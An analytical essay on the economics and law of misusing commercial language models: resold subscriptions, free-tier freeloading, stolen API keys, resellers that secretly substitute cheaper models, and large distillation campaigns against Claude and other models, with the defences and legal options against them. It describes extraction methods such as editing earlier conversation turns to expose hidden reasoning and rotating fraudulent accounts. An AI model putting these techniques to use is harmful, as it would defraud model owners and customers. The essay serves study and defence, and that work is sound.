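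Suppose a reseller buys 100 plans at $200 a month, puts 20 customers on each, and charges every customer $25 a month. The reseller takes in $50,000 a month and pays the model's owner $20,000. If each customer's monthly usage would cost $100 at API prices, the 2,000 customers use $200,000 worth a month.

If one customer in ten would otherwise have paid the API price, the owner would have sold 200 × $100 = $20,000 worth of usage, the same amount it received for the plans. It has therefore lost no revenue, rather than $180,000, but serving the other customers uses computing capacity. If answering costs the owner 30% of the API price, serving all 2,000 customers costs $60,000, while serving only the 200 would have cost $6,000. The owner therefore loses $40,000 that month instead of making $14,000.

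Model owners can look for unofficial resale by comparing what a subscriber pays with how much the account is used, as NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. The comparison can also flag an honest subscriber who works long hours, so the owner needs other signs of sharing before closing an account.

Providers earn no fees from free plans to cover the cost of computing. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn the free allowances of 64 services into APIs. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. About a fifth of the routes to a model could choose or switch between accounts, which lets someone with several accounts use the free allowance of each.

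The company that loses computing capacity may not be the one that made the model. One project turned the customer-service chatbot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, into a back end for programming tools. Whoever pays for such a chatbot also pays for the extra computing. Hou and colleagues counted projects and studied their code but did not measure how many questions people sent through them, so the total cost is unknown.

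### Stolen keys and cards

An API key is a secret string of characters that a model's owner uses to identify which customer to bill. Developers sometimes leave keys in code that anyone can read, and criminals also steal them from companies' systems. Security researchers call the use of stolen access to language models "LLMjacking". The thief can use the model or sell access to it until the customer or the owner notices.

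That can take a while. Anthropic describes a criminal who used one stolen key for about three weeks. Suppose a thief has 1,000 buyers who each send 100 questions a day. At 2.8 cents a question, as in the earlier Claude Fable 5.2 example, the key owner's bill grows by $2,800 a day and reaches $58,800 after three weeks. Selling that access at 10% of list price would earn the thief only $5,880.

If the model's owner insists on payment, the customer loses the full $58,800 and the owner makes its normal profit. If the owner cancels the bill, the customer loses nothing and the owner loses what it spent on computing, about $17,640 at 30% of list price. The owner also bears the computing cost when the buyer uses a stolen card, because the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back after the model has already answered the queries.

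Few of the daily losses people quote were measured. In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, but it calculated this from the maximum usage the stolen accounts allowed, not from an actual bill. Lenhard, who used to work on a service that routes requests to AI models, heard of companies losing millions of dollars a day to various kinds of abuse. He doesn't name the companies, and his figure includes abuse of free credits.

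The best-documented legal case concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In late July 2024, the company discovered that people were using its customers' keys to make forbidden content. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

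Security Affairs reports that some members of the group wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the rest used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities. The court issued a temporary restraining order and let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft later named four of the accused, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that one of them also ran a proxy for Google's cloud with "what appear to be stolen" keys. teiss reports signs that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

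CISO2CISO reports that some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. These emails make it harder to argue that the scheme never existed, though they do not show who did what.

Storm-2139 probably displaced few sales, because many of its users wanted images that Microsoft does not allow customers to make. It harmed Microsoft and its customers through the computing it used, the bills charged to customers whose credentials were stolen, the legal work, and the risk that the public would associate Microsoft with the images. It also harmed the people depicted, who had no part in the transaction.

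### Cheaper models under a premium name

A reseller can also cut its costs by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers by fingerprinting, which involves sending a model a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a separate check on models the researchers could already identify, the method was right 96% of the time.

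| Sold as | Price compared with the official one | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | The same | GLM-4-9B, a small free model |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% higher | Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | About seven times as high | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

The most striking match, in the first row, may be wrong. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. The resellers may have used a model missing from the researchers' list, or sent different questions to different models.

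A model's fingerprint can also match when the reseller's service is poor. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but they answered about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but reduced the time it spent reasoning, which would save them money.

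Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with questions these models usually get right and cheaper ones often get wrong. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the resellers' answers with the official ones. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence that cheap resellers are worse.

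When the researchers tested again 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine flagged resellers still gave different results. Another reseller, which charged full price, had passed the first test but now sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Part of its traffic may have gone to an older model. The test can miss a substitute that is similar to the original model. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

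Resellers can also overcharge by counting more tokens. OpenAI's own service counted 36 input tokens for one question, but three resellers reported about 4,400, most of them at the reduced rate for text that the model has recently processed. Five of the 20 resellers reported large surpluses, and the researchers confirmed from account balances that at least one charged for them. If the reduced rate is a tenth of the normal one, a reseller with a 90% discount would still charge 1.7 times the official price for that question's input. The surplus matters much less for long questions. It may come from hidden instructions that the reseller adds rather than from false counting.

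Neither study includes the resellers' own account. Wu and colleagues keep the names secret, and Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers because doing so might have changed what they were measuring.

When a reseller answers a request with a cheap model of its own, the owner of the premium model spends no computing on it but may lose a sale and some of its reputation. Someone who sees "Gemini" fail a medical exam has no obvious reason to suspect the reseller. Of the 187 papers that used these services, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals, so any wrong results could reach many readers. Zhang and colleagues say this substitution damages the owners' reputations, but they did not measure whether anyone thought less of a model or stopped buying it.

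### Claude answering as Kimi and DeepSeek

Anthropic has accused two Chinese AI companies of passing off a competitor's model as their own. In September 2026 it alleged that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and shown them Claude's answers. Anthropic said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about as many as a light user might send.

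Anthropic says DeepSeek was more selective. It allegedly looked for customers using certain programming tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic says both companies also saved Claude's answers to train their own models.

The public evidence is Anthropic's description of its own records, which outsiders cannot check. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) repeats the allegations and includes no reply from either company. Customers could test the claim in future by fingerprinting the answers they get, though a company that reroutes only a few requests would be hard to catch.

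If the allegation is true, the reputational effect is reversed, because Kimi and DeepSeek got the credit for Claude's work. Anthropic could lose sales outside China as a result. It says many of the relayed requests came through routing services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use, and a customer there impressed by "Kimi" might have had less reason to pay for Claude.

The companies' customers also lost privacy. Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database in requests relayed by DeepSeek, and internal code from major Chinese companies in requests relayed by Moonshot. These users had chosen a Chinese model and probably did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

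### How customers' questions become training data

A reseller handles both the customer's question and the model's answer, so it can keep a copy of each exchange. A developer of another model can use these pairs directly for distillation. Real customers' questions are especially useful because they cover practical work that is hard to imitate with invented prompts, such as repairing a large program over many steps.

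Buying a log can also be cheaper than generating new answers. At 2.8 cents each, a million exchanges would cost $28,000. A developer that buys the log for $5,000 saves $23,000, and the reseller earns money twice from the same exchanges. A reseller that expects this second income can charge its customers less than it pays for access.

Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought logs of this kind from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax, a Chinese maker of language models, set up a reseller through a shell company to collect them. Anthropic points out that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This is weak evidence of the motive, since an ordinary reseller in China might also focus on models that customers there cannot buy directly, though the hidden ownership is more suspicious. Free Press Journal's report of the accusations includes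 no reply from either company.

Other developers are accused of sending their own questions through the same proxy networks, in campaigns of millions of exchanges. One of them is Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A model's owner can look for unusual patterns in such questions, but purchases of logs are harder to detect because the buyer never contacts the owner and the questions come from people doing ordinary work.

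Owners can make the logs less useful by withholding part of what the model produces. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which gives another model less to learn from. Anthropic also asks the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. This may stop a reseller from collecting more exchanges, but it cannot recover the ones already sold.

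## The distillation campaigns against American language models (2024–2026)

A developer that buys a reseller's logs gets whatever questions the reseller's customers asked, along with the answers. To teach its model a particular skill, it does better to write its own questions and collect the answers. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this since at least late 2024, sending many millions of questions to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and training their own models on the replies. If the accusations are true, these are the largest known cases of extraction, and most of the harm to the owners would have to come from competition, because the copiers paid for at least some of the answers.

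The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Both use the same technique, so the dispute is about permission, fake accounts and what the copier does with the result.

### Who accused whom

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation after DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its API's restrictions to collect the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. OpenAI also wrote to a House of Representatives committee in 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026),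 OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google reported a much smaller attack, of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table lists its counts of exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. The June figure comes from a letter to American lawmakers, which Lawfare describes.

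| Published in 2026 | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
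| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In February, Anthropic put the total for the three companies at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it also accused SenseTime and MiniMax of getting Claude's answers through resellers, but gave no counts for them.

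The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June letter covers 45 days, and only the nine in April fall outside the September period. At an even rate, those nine days account for about 5.8 million exchanges, which would bring the total to roughly 157 million, not 180 million. At the same rate, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September figure took place by 5 June. Traffic would then have risen from 640,000 exchanges a day to 2.3 million to reach the other 128 million over the next 56 days. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The September figure may also be higher because Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

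Not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot's total seems to include its own customers' requests, which it allegedly forwarded to Claude, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help build its model-training software. That would help a competitor too, but as programming work rather than as training data.

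Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests. It says the details matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic has not published the records.

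Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the evidence. It competes with the accused companies and supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. In July it urged the government to tighten them, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by distilling without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). This interest is a reason to treat the counts separately from Anthropic's claims about how much the campaigns helped its rivals, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

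### The American advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's second report, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory covers models from several American companies, so it supports the accusation for models other than Claude. But the agencies may have relied partly on what those companies told them.

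The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model that R1 is based on. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, came out after that, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original versions.

Part of this may be explained if the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, which were released under the same names and included a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and V3.1 in August. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which is hard to describe as mid-2025, so either the period or the list seems to be wrong. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list is poor evidence about the original R1, which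 made the company famous.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets people build on the model freely. Training on that model's answers would not normally be theft, and it would displace no sales of API access.

### What the answers would have cost

The 16 million exchanges from February allow a rough estimate of the fees. If each request contained 1,000 tokens and each reply 2,000, Claude read 16 billion tokens and wrote 32 billion. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received at the time, so the fees would have been

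16,000 × $3 + 32,000 × $15 = $528,000

Opus 4.6, a larger model, cost $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received, which raises the total to $880,000. The length of the exchanges affects the total more than the choice of model. Lambert guesses that they averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, because the companies wanted programming and other long tasks. The total also depends on the balance between tokens sent and received, since a programming tool may send Claude many pages of code to get back a few changed lines.

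| Tokens sent per exchange | Tokens received | 16 million exchanges, Sonnet prices | 16 million exchanges, Opus prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |
| 23,000 | 2,000 | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 8,000 | 17,000 | $4.5 million | $7.4 million |

Assuming the same lengths, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would have cost between $8.3 million and $70 million at Opus list prices. A company that bought access through cheap proxies, or shared flat-rate subscriptions among its staff, would have paid less.

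The fees are tiny compared with what the American companies spend. According to data from the research group Epoch AI, cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Even $70 million is less than half a percent of that. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly calls the expected cost of such a campaign trivial next to the value of the capabilities.

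But the copier saves less than $18 billion by paying the fees, because it still has to train a base model, buy or rent chips, pay researchers and work out which answers are useful. The $18 billion also paid for things that Claude's answers do not contain, such as failed experiments and unreleased models. A fairer measure of the saving is what the copier would have paid for the next best source of training data. It could have hired people to write examples, or used a free model whose licence allows distillation, with worse results. Nobody has published that figure for any of the named companies.

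The advisory argues that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report explains that the figure covers only V3's final training run, not the research before it. Adding API fees would probably not change the figure much. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost about $70,000 at the longest exchange length and the Opus prices in the table. But DeepSeek probably used other American models as well, and good data can be worth far more than it costs to buy.

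### What an owner loses when the copier pays

When a copier pays full price, the model's owner profits from the copying. If answering queries costs Anthropic 30% of its list price, $8.3 million in fees would leave it $5.8 million. If the copier pays with stolen cards and the banks reverse the charges, Anthropic loses the $2.5 million it spent on computing. Anthropic says that proxy services used fake or stolen cards and stolen API keys, but doesn't say what share of the traffic they paid for that way.

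The larger loss may come later, when the copier sells or gives away a better model. Wildeford argues that American companies have to recover billions in training costs from their customers, while a rival that saved on development can charge little or release its weights for free. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also warns that copying erodes the American laboratories' economic base.

Estimating this loss requires knowing how many customers the rival won from the owner and how many of those it won because of distillation. Suppose a rival's customers give it work that would cost $500 million a year at the owner's prices. If $50 million of that work would otherwise have gone to the owner, and the rival won a fifth of this lost work because of distillation, the owner loses $10 million in sales and $7 million in profit. The owner also earned $5.8 million from the copier's fees, so its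 net loss in the first year is $1.2 million. If the rival won half of the lost work because of distillation, the net loss is $11.7 million.

Many customers of Chinese models would not count as lost sales for Anthropic, because they are in China and cannot buy Claude from Anthropic. A company in Germany that runs the free weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, might otherwise have bought Claude, although Alibaba earns nothing from that use. Qwen's revenue could therefore overstate or understate Anthropic's loss.

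None of the accusers has estimated either share. In its June letter, Anthropic put American spending on AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and warned that the attacks would make it a "massive subsidy" for competitors. That figure is what American companies have invested, and they still own what they bought. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Any estimate of lost sales would have to start with that measurement.

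### How much distillation adds to a rival's model

Experiments on small models show that training on a strong model's reasoning can work much better than training on its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B, a small free model from Meta, on the written reasoning of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the share of problems Llama-3.2-3B then solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

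| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The gain on the easier problems is very large, but much of it probably came from learning to work step by step and present an answer, which the student hardly did before training. Meta reported that its instruction-tuned version of the same model scored about 78% on GSM8K, though under different test conditions. On the harder problems, training on the commercial models' reasoning raised the student's score by one to five percentage points over training on plain questions and answers. A large Chinese developer already has models that can reason, so the second column may be the better guide to what it would gain.

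Anthropic has published a result for a more capable student model. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, so the details hidden by the summaries added 8.6 points. The article does not give the score of a student trained without Claude's output, which is needed to measure the full benefit of distilling Claude.

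Lambert doubts that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. He helped build Olmo 3, an open American model, and calls training on other models' outputs one of researchers' most useful methods. But he thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's training sets. That is enough to make a real difference, but he would not call it crucial.

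One of his reasons is that more data from a better model does not always help. Researchers have often found that training on a particular model's outputs made the student model worse, and it takes work to find out why. Another reason is reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing, so a company can use Claude to write the problems or grade the answers but not to make the attempts.

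Lambert wrote this in February 2026, and later figures weaken part of his argument. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek is 80 times the one he dismissed, and it covers only two weeks. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as that Olmo 3 training set. His points about reinforcement learning and unsuitable teacher models still apply because they do not depend on volume.

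The number of exchanges may also be a poor measure of how much distillation contributed. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If that is true, the last hundred million exchanges may have added little. The "sheer scale" of the campaigns is therefore weak evidence for the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development. Testing that claim would require training the same model with and without the data from the American models, and only the accused companies can do that.

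### Replies and counter-accusations

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In April 2026 the White House circulated a memo by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, which accused mainly Chinese groups of deliberate, large-scale distillation. China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that, after the September disclosures, China warned it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Neither statement addresses specifics such as the alleged links between accounts and named companies. Anthropic's reports contain no replies from those companies.

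Qian, a commentator quoted by ASIS International, argues that belief in the accusations, "whether fully substantiated or not", leads American officials to see technological competition with China as a matter of national security instead of innovation. This matters for judging commercial harm because officials can accept a security argument without evidence that any company lost a sale.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A Chinese developer could similarly argue that learning from Claude's answers is legitimate even if some of the accounts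 were fraudulent. The comparison makes it harder for the American companies to treat learning from someone else's text as theft in itself, though it does not excuse the use of stolen credit cards.

A reader replying to Lambert's article pointed out that Anthropic can also learn from Chinese developers, who tend to publish their methods and models. That benefit might offset some of Anthropic's loss, though nobody has measured it either.

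Lambert and Anthropic both connect distillation to China's chip shortage, but in different ways. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limiting chip sales also limits distillation. Lambert argues that companies that cannot get enough chips have more reason to buy answers from an API, because another company's chips produce them. Both effects could be real, since a company needs chips to train on the answers but gains more from using another company's chips to produce them when it has few of its own. Lambert still expects chip restrictions to slow Chinese companies far more than efforts against distillation, which he considers almost impossible to stop.

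### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

By October, Anthropic was reporting "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

The figure covers only Claude's full written reasoning, which customers normally see in summary. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before, a drop of 90% to 99%. The figure doesn't count the summaries and final answers, which a copier can also use for training.

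Anthropic has taken three sets of measures to protect its models' hidden reasoning. The first limits who can work with that reasoning. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with some of Anthropic's newest models, because copiers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The second is a two-stage filter that detects and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. The third penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

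Anthropic's own experiment suggests that the defences reduce the benefit of copying by less than they reduce the number of reasoning tokens. Even if copiers lost access to all full reasoning, they could still train on summaries, and the student model that did so scored 71.8% instead of 80.4%, a loss of about a tenth.

Independent tests also suggest that hiding the reasoning helps only with some tasks. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports on nine defences that change a model's output to make it less useful for training, each tested on three benchmarks. In 26 of the 27 combinations, distillation remained 93% to 103% as effective as with no defence. The exception was removing the reasoning, which cut effectiveness to 46% on a set of maths problems but made little difference on the other two benchmarks. Both the original model and the copy came from the Qwen family, and the copier did not try to get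 around the defences, so the results may not carry over to Claude.

Anthropic can count only the extraction attempts it detects, so its figures would fall if copiers switched to methods its filters miss, even if the copying continued. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that researchers in related fields have often tested defences against attackers who did not adapt, and that others later broke those defences. Anthropic was measuring real attackers, who had good reason to adapt. But the restriction on new accounts had been in force for only six weeks, and it exempted older accounts, which may make those accounts more valuable to resellers.

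Even a real 90% cut could leave copiers with plenty of material. A tenth of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would be 15 million, close to the total for all three companies that Anthropic reported with alarm in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. That might still be enough if the value of extra examples falls quickly, and Anthropic's remark that it got significant gains from fewer exchanges suggests that it may.

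The defences also burden honest customers. Some developers have to change their software to fit the new rules on editing conversations. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but a company that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 blocked and have to pay for them. Testifying to a Senate committee that April, Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and judged the companies' success so far as mixed.

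Anthropic also says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing the copiers' business, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At Opus prices, a trillion tokens would bring in about $7 million if nearly all of them were sent to Claude, as in the fee table's row for 23,000 tokens sent, and about $18 million if two thirds were Claude's answers. The lost sales are therefore probably in the tens of millions of dollars. This is one of the few points on which Anthropic's statement goes against its commercial interest. As the company says, the copiers are paying customers, so an owner that does nothing earns more in the short run. An owner that acts alone may also just send them to a competitor with weaker defences.

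### Legal remedies

The owners' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, so the simplest claim would be breach of contract. The owner would have to show who was behind the fake accounts, find a court with jurisdiction over a company in China, and prove how much it lost. If the copier paid its fees, the owner would have to estimate how many customers the copier won through distillation, which nobody has done. Owners have also enforced the rule unevenly. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers used to worry about the rule, but says no owner has taken action against any of them.

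Copyright gives American AI companies little help against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by a computer. An answer that Claude writes by itself may therefore have no copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign their customers whatever rights they have in the answers, which makes it harder for either company to sue someone for copying those answers.

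Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, points out that anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, so they are hard to call secret. The best counterargument is that a copier with thousands of coordinated accounts learns more about the model than any ordinary customer could. LawAI thinks the case would be different if copiers had obtained information that customers never see, such as the full hidden reasoning. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu of doing this. If Anthropic could prove it in court, its trade secret claim would be much stronger than one based on answers alone.

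The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife offered free life-insurance quotes on a public website that drew on its private database, and its competitors had someone use a program to request more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. In 2024 the same court upheld a judgment that the competitors had misappropriated a trade secret.

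An owner could argue that a language model is like the database in *Compulife*, since customers can get individual answers but not the whole model. The comparison is imperfect because the competitors in that case obtained a large part of the database, whereas a distilled model has its own weights and may behave quite differently from the original. American law also allows people to work out a trade secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. A copier who lied about its identity to get an account would find it harder to use that defence than a customer who only broke the rule against competing.

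Fraud may be easier to prove than theft of the model. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whether or not using the model's answers is legal. But the proxy service, rather than the developer, may have used the card, and a prosecutor would then have to show that the developer knew. Anthropic lists bans, identity checks and technical safeguards among its responses to distillation, but no lawsuit.

The American government has concentrated on penalties that do not require a model's owner to win a court case. In an April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology for its Kimi K3 model. *White House accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic tech for K3* reports that officials warned of sanctions and export restrictions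 against companies that distil covertly on a large scale. IAPS supports penalties of this kind, arguing that the companies knew they were breaking the terms of service and continued because detection alone did them so little harm.

The September advisory instead recommends technical steps, including subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. Like the noise that *Caliber* adds to suspicious accounts, this would give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake. It would also not stop copiers from using logs of ordinary customers' conversations, which Martindale considers much harder to prevent than direct attacks. Officials could sanction a company that bought such logs, but they would first have to discover the purchase.
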